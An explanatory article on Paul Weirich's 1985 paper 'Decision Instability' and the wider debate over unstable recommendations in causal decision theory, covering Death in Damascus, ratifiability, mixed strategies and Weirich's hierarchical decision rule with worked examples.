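# Paul Weirich's "Decision Instability" (1985) and unstable choices in causal decision theory

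## How causal decision theory's advice can change as an agent decides

Decision theory studies what it is rational to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the option's possible outcomes would be, weighted by their probabilities. In causal decision theory, these weights reflect how likely the option is to cause each outcome. In most problems, the theory recommends the same option throughout the agent's deliberation. In some, though, leaning towards one option is evidence that another would be better. An agent who follows the theory in these problems leans towards one option, recalculates, and finds that another now has higher expected utility.

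Paul Weirich argued in "Decision Instability", a 1985 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, that causal decision theory needs an amendment to handle these problems. Some causal decision theorists reply that the theory needs no amendment. Others prefer a theory whose recommendations never change in this way. Weirich calls instability an open problem in his survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

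### Two kinds of expected utility

Suppose a student reasons that they will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that they should therefore not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reasoning overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Expected utility has to use the probability of each outcome *if* the agent takes the option, and this "if" can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, the probability is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent takes the option. On the causal reading, it is how likely the option would be to produce the outcome. The two readings usually agree, but they differ when one event is a sign of another without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but it doesn't cause the next toss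 to do so.

The difference is easy to write down when the agent can sort the possibilities into states of the world that no available option influences. Let u(A, K) be the utility of taking option A in state K. Then:

- causal expected utility of A = the sum, over all states K, of P(K) × u(A, K)
- evidential expected utility of A = the sum, over all states K, of P(K given A) × u(A, K)

The causal and evidential sums differ only in their weights. The causal sum uses the agent's present probabilities for the states, while the evidential sum uses the probabilities the agent would have on learning that they take A.

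Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential expected utility of $900,000 and taking both has one of $101,000, so evidential decision theory favors taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory favors taking both, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Two-boxers such as Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, hold that the million is either there or not and that the agent's choice can't change this.

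That recommendation doesn't change as the agent decides. An agent who grows surer of taking both boxes also grows surer that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

### Death in Damascus

The advice is no longer steady in a story from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the founding papers of causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man to expect him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces the tale through Somerset Maugham's *Sheppey* (1933) to versions from the ninth century or earlier.

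Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, with entries made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be. He cannot change the entry now, but he would treat his being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper 1986) assigns a utility of −100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve. If the man starts out 60% confident that the book names Damascus, staying has an expected utility of −60 and going to Aleppo −40, so he begins to expect that he will go. But a good predictor would have foreseen that, so his confidence that the book names Damascus falls, say to 40%. Staying now has an expected utility of −40 and going −60. He therefore leans towards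 staying, which is evidence that the book names Damascus after all, and his confidence returns to where it started.

The conditional expected utility of A on the supposition of B is A's causal expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that they take B. Suppose the man trusts the predictions almost completely. On the supposition that he stays, staying is worth about −100 and going about 0. On the supposition that he goes, these values swap. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a decision as unstable when every option A has an alternative B with a higher conditional expected utility than A on the supposition that the agent takes A.

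Gallow points out in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that an option's causal expected utility is a weighted average of its expected utilities conditional on the agent taking each available option. The weights are how likely the agent thinks they are to take each one. When the agent's leanings shift, the weights shift too, so the theory's ranking of the options, and therefore its recommendation, can change even though the payoffs and the predictor's reliability stay the same.

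The advice can change even without a predictor. Gallow imagines a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria and knows that one of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, but not which one. The traveller can stop only one of them. History books record that the library burned, so whichever general the traveller stops, the other must have had the orders. Stopping the other general would therefore have prevented the fire.

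### A version in which the cities differ

The theory's failure to settle on a city is harder to dismiss as unimportant in asymmetric versions of the story, which Armendt credits to a 1984 paper by Reed Richter. In the original, the man has no reason to prefer either city. In Harper's asymmetric version, staying in Damascus gives him a chance to visit his mother, which adds 5 to the value of Damascus whether or not Death finds him there.

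In an illustrative case with the same pattern, survival is worth 10, staying in Damascus adds 1 whether or not the agent survives, and the prediction is 90% reliable.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 11 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

If the man stays, the probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.9, so staying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 and going is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If he goes, the probability is 0.1, so staying is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10 and going is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The bonus for staying reduces going's advantage in the first case, but only to 7 points, compared with staying's advantage of 9 points in the second.

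If p is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 11 − 10p and going is worth 10p. The two options tie between these suppositions, at p = 0.55, where each is worth 5.5. Causal decision theory recommends Aleppo when p is above 0.55 and Damascus when it is below. Given the 90% reliability, p reaches 0.55 when the man is 56.25% confident that he will stay, so any more confidence in staying favors leaving. Some philosophers think deliberation should settle at such a tie.

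All of this assumes that people can assign probabilities to their own options while they are still deciding. Isaac Levi denied this, arguing that people cannot predict their choice while deliberating about it. If Levi is right, the man has no probabilities for his options, so his other beliefs cannot change in response to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with James Joyce, who holds that deliberators may assign probabilities to their own acts as they would to any other event, even though causal decision theory can calculate expected utilities without them.

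### Ratifiable options

The usual analysis of such cases comes from evidential decision theory. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) was the main statement of that theory, but Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that its rule sometimes picks the wrong act. The second edition (1983) therefore required a rational decision to be ratifiable. A decision to perform an act is ratifiable if that act has the highest expected desirability by the probabilities the agent expects to have once they have finally decided on it. The reference entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* puts the maxim as choosing "for the person one expects to be once one has chosen", and describes a two-step procedure of striking out the unratifiable acts and then maximizing expected utility among the rest. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who had settled on one box would see that taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more,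 so the procedure rules out one-boxing and leaves two-boxing.

Causal decision theorists adopted the idea but used their own formula, and Weirich and Harper had the agent suppose the option itself rather than a decision to take it. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) calls option A ratifiable if and only if, on the supposition that the agent takes A, no option has a higher causal expected utility than A. Ratifiability is attractive because an agent who takes a ratifiable option, and updates on having taken it, still finds it best, whereas committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment was a mistake.

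Not everyone accepts that this evidence should influence the agent's choice. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, argues that considerations of stability give no reasons for or against an option.

Even for those who accept the ratifiability requirement, it settles a problem only when exactly one option meets it, and sometimes not even then. In both versions of Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, so the requirement rules out every option unless the man can toss a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Other problems have more than one ratifiable option. Skyrms describes a "Nice Demon" who predicts which of two acts the agent will perform and arranges a reward for a correct prediction, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If the prediction is wrong, the agent gets nothing. Whichever act the agent supposes she will perform, that act is worth its full reward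 and the other is worth 0, so both are ratifiable.

The recommendation again depends on which act the agent is leaning toward, but following it strengthens that leaning, whereas in the Damascus case following it would reverse the leaning. According to causal expected utility, an agent who is more than two-thirds sure that the demon predicted the first act should perform it, and deciding to do so will make the agent even surer of that prediction. The first act is also ratifiable, although an agent who performed the second act could expect twice as much.

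The only ratifiable option can also be a poor one. Harper discusses a game, devised by Skyrms, in which the agent chooses one of three shells and the money under them depends on what a very good predictor predicted the agent would choose. If the predictor predicted the first shell, there are ten cents under it and nothing under the others. If the predictor predicted the second, there is $10 under the second and $100 under the third. If the predictor predicted the third, there is $20 under the third and $200 under the second. Only the first shell is ratifiable, but at least one of the others has a higher causal expected utility unless the agent is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor predicted the first.

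### Why evidential decision theory does not waver

Ordinary evidential decision theory's advice doesn't change in this way, because the theory weights the states by their probability given the option being evaluated. An option's evidential expected utility is therefore its self-conditional expected utility, which is what the option is worth on the supposition that the agent takes it. In the illustration this is 2 for staying and 1 for going. As the man leans one way or the other, he changes his mind about which option he will take, but not about where Death would probably be if he took it, so the theory recommends staying throughout. In the symmetric story it finds a tie between two equally bad options, which even a small bonus for Damascus would break.

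Meacham adds that an evidential theorist cannot even make the comparison behind instability. Once the man supposes that he goes to Aleppo, staying has probability zero, so its evidential expected utility is undefined. However, versions of evidential decision theory that adopt Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement can be unstable.

Richter thought such cases showed that evidential decision theory was better than causal decision theory, and Harper reports a game that Richter built to support this view. The agent and a partner each choose between two options, and the agent expects the partner to make the same choice. If both choose the first, each gets 10. If they differ, each gets 100. If both choose the second, each loses 1,000. Richter concludes that the agent ought to choose the first. Under causal decision theory, that choice is not stable. An agent who supposes they will choose the first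 option expects the partner to choose it too, and the second option then looks worth about 100, compared with 10 for the first.

The verdict is hard to reject, but a causal theorist cannot justify it simply by using the evidential calculation. The first option looks safe when each option's expected utility is calculated on the assumption that the agent chooses it, and the same kind of calculation favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

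### Strange cases or a faulty theory

Gibbard and Harper saw the instability when they introduced the Damascus story, but did not revise the theory. They argued that evidence that the man will end up in Aleppo is equally evidence that Damascus is safer, and that evidence that he will stay in Damascus is equally evidence that Aleppo is safer. If his evidence is like this, a recommendation based on it should shift with his expectations about where he will go. They concluded that "the strangeness lies in the cases", not in maximizing causal expected utility. Meacham notes in support that the instability need not produce odd behavior in the original story, since the man will still end up in one city or the other.

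The reply is most convincing there, because the cities are equally good and a firmer recommendation would gain the man nothing. It is less convincing in Richter's game, where the agent could lose 1,000 by choosing one of the two options and would benefit from guidance. Gibbard and Harper's observation about the evidence still holds in that game: an agent about to choose the first option has good reason to believe that the second would pay more.

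## Weirich's 1985 paper and the case against unstable advice

Weirich's "Decision Instability" is an eight-page response to Reed Richter's "Rationality Revisited" (1984), which had attacked causal decision theory in the same journal a year earlier. Richter preferred evidential decision theory, but Weirich thought the causal theory could be repaired. The account below relies on descriptions of the paper's main points by Armendt, by Meacham, and by Weirich in his later writings.

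### The amendment

One could reply to Richter that the theory needs no repair, because its advice changes only when the agent's beliefs do. Weirich considers this view and rejects it, too quickly in Armendt's opinion. Armendt compares the theory to an adviser, who shouldn't waver for no reason but should update the advice when relevant news keeps arriving. The comparison is less reassuring in Damascus, where the news is the man's own leaning, so following the advice makes it out of date. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) similarly objects that expected utilities calculated just before a decision leave out the information that the decision itself provides.

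The 1985 paper's remedy is a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement that suits causal decision theory. Jeffrey's version rates a decision by the expected utility of the act it selects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong with the example of a driver who comes to a flooded stretch of highway. Driving through it may have a high expected utility because it is the quickest way to the destination. But deciding to drive through it may have a low expected utility because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car, in which case the decision would not lead to the act.

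Weirich instead defines an option's ratifiability on the supposition that the agent carries it out, not merely that they decide to. In Death in Damascus, this makes little difference as long as the man does what he decides to do. But if his camel might go lame on the road, deciding to go to Aleppo is weaker evidence about Death's appointment book than being in Aleppo, because Death predicts where the man will be.

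Weirich had already proposed another way to close the gap between decision and act. In *A decision maker's options* (1983), he argued that an agent's options should be understood as the decisions the agent might make. PhilArchive lists that paper among the 1985 paper's references. On this view, the driver should compare deciding to drive through with deciding to turn back, and the risk of getting stuck counts against the first decision from the start.

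The amendment explains what is wrong with each city, but it doesn't tell the man where to go. Weirich rules out tossing a coin by supposing that Death would know about the toss and interrupt his other appointments to find the man wherever he was. Skyrms also mentions that tossing the coin might not be worthwhile, or that the predictor might foresee how it lands. Armendt regards such penalties for tossing a coin as an outside restriction on the man's options, but also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. People sometimes have to choose without a suitable coin, so a general theory has to cover the restricted problem in any case.

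### Knowing in advance what one will do

Weirich also argued that unstable advice conflicts with ordinary self-knowledge. Meacham attributes the argument to both Weirich's paper and Richter's "Further Comments on Decision Instability" (1986). It has three premises:

- In problems like Death in Damascus, it is generally rationally permissible to know what one will do before doing it.
- In such a problem, an agent who knows what they will do does not maximize causal expected utility by doing it.
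- Causal decision theory permits only options that maximize causal expected utility.

If all three are true, causal decision theory rules out foreknowledge that a rational person may have.

The claim that foreknowledge prevents maximizing is the most secure, because it follows from the definition of instability. When choices are unstable, an agent who is certain of taking an option finds some alternative better. The conflict also arises well short of certainty. In the earlier illustration with a bonus for Damascus, staying maximizes causal expected utility only if the man is at most 56.25% confident that he will stay. Going to Aleppo maximizes it only if he is at most 43.75% confident that he will go, so by the theory's standard he can rationally go only if he thinks he is more likely to stay.

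Skyrms obtains a related result for a "Mean Demon", who is certain to predict correctly which of two acts the agent will do. She loses 50 if she does the first act and he predicted it, 100 if she does the second and he predicted it, and nothing if she does the act he did not predict. If she knows that she will maximize causal expected utility and knows how she would break a tie, no probabilities for her acts are consistent with what she knows. If she knows that she will maximize but not how she would break a tie, she can only assign two-thirds to the first act and one-third to the second, which makes the acts equally bad. If she maximizes without knowing that she will, any probabilities are possible. An agent can therefore maximize in such a problem, but she cannot foresee how she will do it.

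A causalist might question the last premise by saying that the theory evaluates a choice using the beliefs that led to it. The man could then choose Aleppo while he was still unsure, and learn from his choice that he was going there. But he can still turn around on the road, so he faces a new choice, and given his new beliefs the theory now recommends Damascus.

Most of the dispute is about whether the foreknowledge is permissible. The argument only requires the man to have it before he acts, so it doesn't matter if, as Levi would claim, he can't have it while he deliberates. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that deciding to do something, like predicting it, gives a person a view of their own future, but a decision bases that view on reasons for acting. A man who has decided on Aleppo and is packing his bags knows where he is going without a forecast of his own behavior. Joyce's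 principle is that free agents need not fit their beliefs about their own acts to the prior evidence. This allows the man to disregard a forecast, but he can still know his own plans.

Some philosophers do require something close to that. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, has assumed that an agent with no ratifiable act should remain in a state of indecision that no option improves on. Schwarz concedes that some problems have no such state and is unsure what to say about them.

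The premise is also ambiguous. A causalist can accept that the man knows he will go to Aleppo and still hold that going is irrational. People sometimes know that they are about to choose badly, and Weirich accepts that a decision rule should identify the rational choice even for someone who is certain to choose irrationally. The argument therefore requires the stronger claim that the man may know he will go and also be rational in going. This claim is plausible if we picture him packing his bags, but anyone who agrees with Gibbard and Harper that every reason to expect Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus has grounds to reject it.

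### Eells's reply

Ellery Eells replied to Weirich in the same issue with *Weirich on decision instability* (1985). Eells was known for defending evidential decision theory with an argument about self-knowledge. If an agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and the agent knows them, the agent learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning would remove the instability in Damascus, since the man's choice would give him no new evidence about Death's book. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics object that people may not know their own beliefs and desires, or how these produce their choices.

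Meacham lists the reply, along with Weirich's paper, among the proposals for revising causal decision theory. The reply also contains a counterexample, on page 477, that Weirich describes as similar to Skyrms's shell game. Weirich thinks it rational to choose the third shell in Skyrms's game, although only the first is ratifiable, and the principle he proposed in 1986 favors the third shell. Eells's intuition about the similar case went against that principle.

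Weirich answers that intuitions like those about the shell game also support the principle in Eells's case. This is unlikely to persuade someone who does not share those intuitions. An agent who chooses the third shell has good evidence that $200 is under the second, so those who think a rational choice must survive such evidence will find Weirich's verdict hard to accept. Others will give more weight to the difference between $20 from the third shell and ten cents from the first.

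### The traveller who dithers

Instability does the man no harm in the original Damascus story, but Richter's 1986 paper changes the story so that it can. In the version that Meacham presents, the man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. He chooses the direction of each step separately. He is hungry, thirsty and tired, so he wants to arrive soon. If he is still in the desert at nightfall, Death's jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city.

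If he follows causal decision theory, he sets off towards Aleppo, say. As he walks, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death will be there too. Eventually Damascus looks better and he turns round, and then the same thing happens in the other direction. After four hours he has just enough time left to reach the nearer city, and he goes there. He could have predicted all of this at the start.

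One might doubt that the agent's steps would change his beliefs if he already expects to turn back. Meacham replies that if they did not, the agent would have no reason to turn back, and his steps towards Aleppo would have been good evidence that he would arrive there. To avoid the puzzle, Meacham adds a chance that each step leads to further involuntary steps in random directions, so that a step towards Aleppo is at least some evidence of ending up there.

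A causalist can blame the man's inability to bind himself to a destination, rather than causal decision theory. If he could bind himself, he would do so immediately and walk straight there. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory in this way against other cases in which agents suffer because they cannot commit themselves. Meacham rejects the defense because a man who can bind himself has more options and so faces a different problem. The defense would be reasonable if no decision rule could help a man who cannot bind himself, but some rules can, including one that tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

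Armendt's advice for unstable problems is simpler. An agent should recognize them and just pick an option, because deliberation takes time and effort, and more of it would typically end in a tie anyway. Picking would save the traveller four hours if he kept to his choice. But he has to choose again at every step, and once he has walked some way towards Aleppo, the options are no longer tied.

Another possible answer comes from Weirich's encyclopedia article, where he uses it against other objections based on sequences of choices. He argues that an agent directly controls only the present choice, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. On this view, the traveller's behavior is consistent with causal decision theory, but a rational man can foresee a pointless four-hour delay and still bring it about.

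### Paying for an expected loss

That answer cannot be given when there is only one choice. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) presents a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money in expectation. A seller offers two boxes, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted what the buyer will do and put money in each box she predicted the buyer would not take.

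Suppose each box costs $1, a full box contains $3, and the seller's prediction is 75% reliable whatever the buyer does. The buyer cannot choose at random. Since the seller never predicts that the buyer will take both boxes, at least one box is full. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box must have a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, compared with nothing for declining, so causal decision theory recommends buying. But whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of being full, so the buyer's expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents.

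Further deliberation does not remove the problem. Suppose the buyer is equally likely to take either box. Each box is worth −$0.25 given that the buyer takes it and at least $1.25 given that the buyer takes the other. The average is at least $0.50, so buying still looks better than declining.

The causalist's best answer is that declining is not ratifiable either. A buyer who declines has good evidence that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes, so buying either of them then looks worth at least $1.25. Since at least one box is always full, declining always passes up a $2 profit. The same kind of reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the loss is harder to excuse here. In Newcomb's problem, someone who finds the opaque box empty could not have obtained the million by leaving the other box behind, whereas the buyer here could always have avoided a loss by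 keeping the dollar.

Another possible answer is that the buyer should be cautious. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that, in unstable problems with a safe option, causal decision theory recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. A sufficiently risk-averse buyer would decline the boxes at these prices. But a more reliable seller can offer a larger prize and still expect a profit. If the seller is 99% reliable and each full box contains $50, the buyer sees at least an even chance of gaining $49 and risks losing only $1, so only extreme caution would justify declining. The seller still expects to make 50 cents.

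Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the sale to a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. Suppose the seller, after making her prediction but a day before the sale, offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose 25 cents on average, so the buyer pays the fee. Refusing the offer and then declining both boxes would have cost nothing.

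Here a causalist can again say that each choice was rational when the buyer made it. The appeal to binding helps less than it did for the traveller. The seller has already made her prediction, so a buyer who could commit a day early would face the same three options with the same expected utilities, and causal decision theory would recommend committing to buy a box.

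## Weirich's rule for problems with no stable choice

In *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985) and his 1986 paper on mixed strategies, William Harper proposed a way to choose when several options are ratifiable or none is. The agent discards the unratifiable options and chooses the remaining option with the highest causal expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent has just before choosing. If no ordinary option is ratifiable, a mixed strategy may be ratifiable.

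### Harper's coin

In the symmetric Damascus story, the mixed strategy is to toss a fair coin. Harper assumes that Death can foresee that the man will toss it but not how it will land. With Harper's utilities, the toss is worth −50 wherever Death is waiting. If the man supposes that he will toss the coin, he has no reason to expect Death in one city rather than the other. Going to either city is then also worth −50, so neither is better than tossing the coin. Harper doesn't consider the need for a coin a defect, because game theory also tells players to randomize when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice.

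Harper can also use randomizing to avoid settling for ten cents in Skyrms's shell game. A device that chooses between the second and third shells is ratifiable if, supposing the agent uses it, the predictor is twice as likely to have expected the second shell as the third. Each of those shells is then worth about $73. By Harper's rule, the device is better than the first shell unless the agent is almost certain that the predictor expected the first.

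Weirich uses the Nice Demon to show why it matters that Harper's rule uses the agent's probabilities from before she decides. Both acts are ratifiable, so if she is 90% sure that the demon predicted the first act, Harper's rule selects it. But the second act has the larger reward, and Weirich's demon never makes a mistake, so if she did the second act she would be certain of getting that reward. Weirich allows that Harper's advice may be plausible for people who need time to think, but he considers it wrong for an ideal agent who thinks instantaneously.

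This objection isn't decisive. The demon has already made his prediction, and doing the second act would not change it. A causalist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for that reason could defend Harper's use of the earlier probabilities the same way.

Weirich's other objection is that the agent may have no usable coin. Harper calls problems with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Weirich thinks some choices in these problems are intuitively rational, and that a comprehensive rule should select them.

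Harper needs fairly demanding conditions. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that a ratifiable option always exists if randomizing carries no penalty and provides no evidence of its own. Without the second condition, there may be no ratifiable option. Halpern imagines a predictor who puts $1,000 in the red box if they expect the agent to take the blue box or to randomize, and in the blue box if they expect the agent to take the red one. Deciding to randomize is then evidence that the money is in the red box, so taking the red box looks better. But deciding to take the red box is evidence that the money is in the blue one.

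Even where a coin would work, Meacham objects to it, as with binding, because an extra option makes a different problem. Here the coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. Meacham agrees that a coin would be useful, but points out that omniscience would be useful too, and that giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient still counts against a decision rule.

Some philosophers suspect that agents can always randomize. Peterson, in a review of Weirich's *Collective Rationality*, suggests that agents may be able to make random choices without a coin or a die. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* reaches a similar view from the idea, which Weirich defended in 1983, that an agent's options are decisions. If so, remaining undecided to a certain degree may also be an option, and it works like a mixed strategy. The post acknowledges that a problem remains if someone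 punishes indecision. Schwarz describes such a case, in which Death foresees firm choices 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision will end. Remaining undecided then means certain death, while picking a city gives the man a 40% chance of living, although neither city is ratifiable.

### Two standards for a good choice

To cover such cases, Weirich reconsidered what makes a choice optimal. Causal decision theory compares what the options would bring about, holding fixed everything that happened before the choice. Weirich objects that part of this past is not independent of the choice. If the man is disposed to go to Aleppo, Death has already responded to that disposition. But if he stayed in Damascus, he would presumably have had a different disposition, and Death would have responded to that instead.

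The alternative is to judge each option along with the past that would accompany it. Weirich removes from the past whatever is not independent of the option, usually the disposition to choose it, and then works forward on the supposition that the agent takes the option. This backtracking standard ranks options by the whole life that would go with them, whereas the causal standard ranks them by their consequences from the present onwards. Used alone, the backtracking standard would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the life of someone who takes one box probably includes a million dollars. Weirich agrees with the usual criticism that such reasoning gives too little weight to what a choice can cause.

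Weirich's compromise first requires an option to satisfy the causal standard relative to the past that goes with that option. The backtracking standard then selects among the options that do. Weirich says he uses backtracking out of a concern for independence, not because he reads expected utility evidentially. However, he has no general theory of which features of the past are independent of a choice, and he discusses only cases where intuitions about this are fairly clear.

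### The rule, step by step

Weirich published the resulting rule in 1986 and developed it in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1988). It works as follows:

1. For each pair of options A and B, calculate the conditional expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. This is the sum, over all states, of the probability that the state would obtain if the agent took B, multiplied by the utility of B in that state. The supposition of A fixes the probabilities and utilities.
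2. Look for paths between options. A path is a series of switches, each to an option that is at least as good as the one the agent is leaving, on the supposition that the agent chooses the one they are leaving.
3. Strike out every opposed option. B opposes A if B is better than A on the supposition of A and no path leads from B back to A.
4. From the unopposed options, take the one with the highest backtracking expected utility. In the problems below, this equals the option's self-conditional expected utility.

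Every ratifiable option is unopposed, because no alternative looks better on the supposition that the agent takes it. An option can also be unopposed when an alternative does look better, if the agent could switch to that alternative and end up back at the original option. Weirich counts such an option as unopposed because he thinks pursuing the improvement is futile.

He later illustrated this in *Reasons and Incentives* (1998), a chapter of his book *Equilibrium and Rationality*. A player in a game of Matching Pennies wants to show the same side of a coin as an opponent who can anticipate the player's reasoning. Whichever side the player shows, the opponent will have anticipated it and will show the other, so the player would have done better to switch. Weirich concludes that an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch.

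The rule always leaves at least one option when the number of options is finite. If a second option opposes a first, the first cannot oppose the second, because it would have to look better on the supposition of the second, and that would be a path back. If a third option opposes the second, no path leads from the third to the second. No path leads from the third to the first either, because the agent could extend it by switching from the first to the second. So neither of the earlier options opposes the third. By the same reasoning, each further opponent must be new, so the series has to stop at an option that nothing opposes.

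### What the rule recommends

The table applies the rule to four problems, using the earlier figures for Damascus and for Newcomb's problem.

| Problem | Backtracking expected utilities | Unopposed options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus with a bonus for staying | Stay 2, go 1 | Both | Stay |
| Nice Demon | First act 1, second act 2 | Both | Second act |
| Shell game | First $0.10, second $10, third $20 | All three | Third shell |
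| Newcomb's problem | One box $900,000, both boxes $101,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In the Damascus case, each city looks better on the supposition that the man chooses the other, so switching to Aleppo leads back to Damascus. In the shell game, the same kind of path connects the second and third shells. The first shell is unopposed because it is ratifiable.

Newcomb's problem shows why the causal test comes first. Taking both boxes looks better whether the agent supposes that she will take one box or both, so she has no reason to switch from two boxes to one. The causal test therefore rules out taking one box before the rule compares backtracking expected utilities, which would favor one box.

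The rule also gives the verdict Richter wanted in his game with a partner, if supposing a choice also revises the agent's view of what the partner will do. Each option looks better when the agent supposes that they will choose the other, so both are unopposed. The first option is worth 10 and the second is worth −1,000. Weirich can therefore agree with Richter about that game and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

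The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale would keep the dollar. Buying a box looks better supposing the buyer declines, but supposing the buyer takes a given box, declining looks better than buying it. Declining is therefore unopposed, and its expected value is zero, compared with an expected loss of 25 cents from buying.

Choosing the third shell is more controversial, because it means rejecting the only ratifiable option. Schwarz considers a similar problem with higher stakes. A god will probably subject a traveller to a mildly unpleasant experience in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever he predicted the traveller would choose. If the god predicted a third city, Homs, he will poison everyone in the other two. A different god is waiting in Homs to torture the traveller. Only Homs is ratifiable, since going there gives the traveller good evidence that going to either of the other cities would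 have meant death. If the predictions are accurate, Weirich's rule permits going to either Aleppo or Damascus.

Going to Homs seems crazy, but Schwarz points out that the traveller could defend it much as people defend taking both boxes, by saying they wish the god had expected an irrational choice and left better options. Schwarz is unsure which answer is right.

The final step can also make a large decision depend on a tiny difference. In an example from *Back to ratificationism?*, an agent may open a black box or a white box. If an almost perfect predictor predicted that the agent would open the black box, the black box contains $2 and the white box $1,000,000. If the predictor predicted the white box, the white box contains $1 and the black box $1,000. Neither box is ratifiable, both are unopposed, and Weirich's rule selects the black box because $2 is more than $1.

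An agent who follows this advice is almost certain, while reaching for the black box, that the white one contains a million dollars. The post argues that evidential decision theory is wrong to recommend the black box for the same reason it is wrong to recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, and this criticism also applies to Weirich's verdict. Weirich could reply that trying to get the million is futile, since deciding on the white box would be evidence that the million was not there. That is a good reason not to switch, but it doesn't show that one extra dollar should determine which box to open.

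### Rabinowicz's objection

Rabinowicz argues in *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989) that Weirich's rule conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should not take an option if another would be better in every state and the choice does not influence the states. A constructed example, not from Rabinowicz, shows how a conflict can arise. An accurate predictor has predicted which of three options the agent will take, and the payoffs depend on the prediction.

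| | One predicted | Two predicted | Third predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Two | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Two yields 1 more than One whatever the predictor predicted. If we suppose that the agent takes One, Two looks better. If we suppose Two, Third looks better, and if we suppose Third, One looks better than Third. This path leads back to whichever option it starts from, so all three are unopposed. The backtracking expected utilities are 10 for One, 1 for Two and 3 for Third, so the rule selects One.

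Without Third, no path would lead from Two back to One. The problem would then have the structure of Newcomb's problem, and the rule would select Two. Adding Third therefore changes the choice from Two to One, even though the agent does not take Third.

That change may be less damaging than it looks. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a decision in which causal decision theory itself appears sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Gallow responds that causalists need a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one. Weirich could say something similar, since removing Third also removes the possibility that the predictor predicted it. But this would not answer the objection from dominance, which concerns only the problem with three options. In that problem, ordinary causal decision theory never prefers One to Two, whatever the agent's probabilities.

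Rabinowicz replaces Weirich's requirement with "moderate" stability, which is somewhat stronger than being unopposed. Every ratifiable option is moderately stable. Rabinowicz proves that this change removes the conflict with dominance.

One simple requirement that does this, though it may not match Rabinowicz's definition, is to allow only switches to whichever option looks best at that point. A dominated option never looks best, so no path of this kind can return to it. In the example, the agent would go from Third to Two instead of One. But in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale, the best switch away from one box is always to the other, so no path would lead back to declining. The rule would then recommend buying a box and losing money on average.

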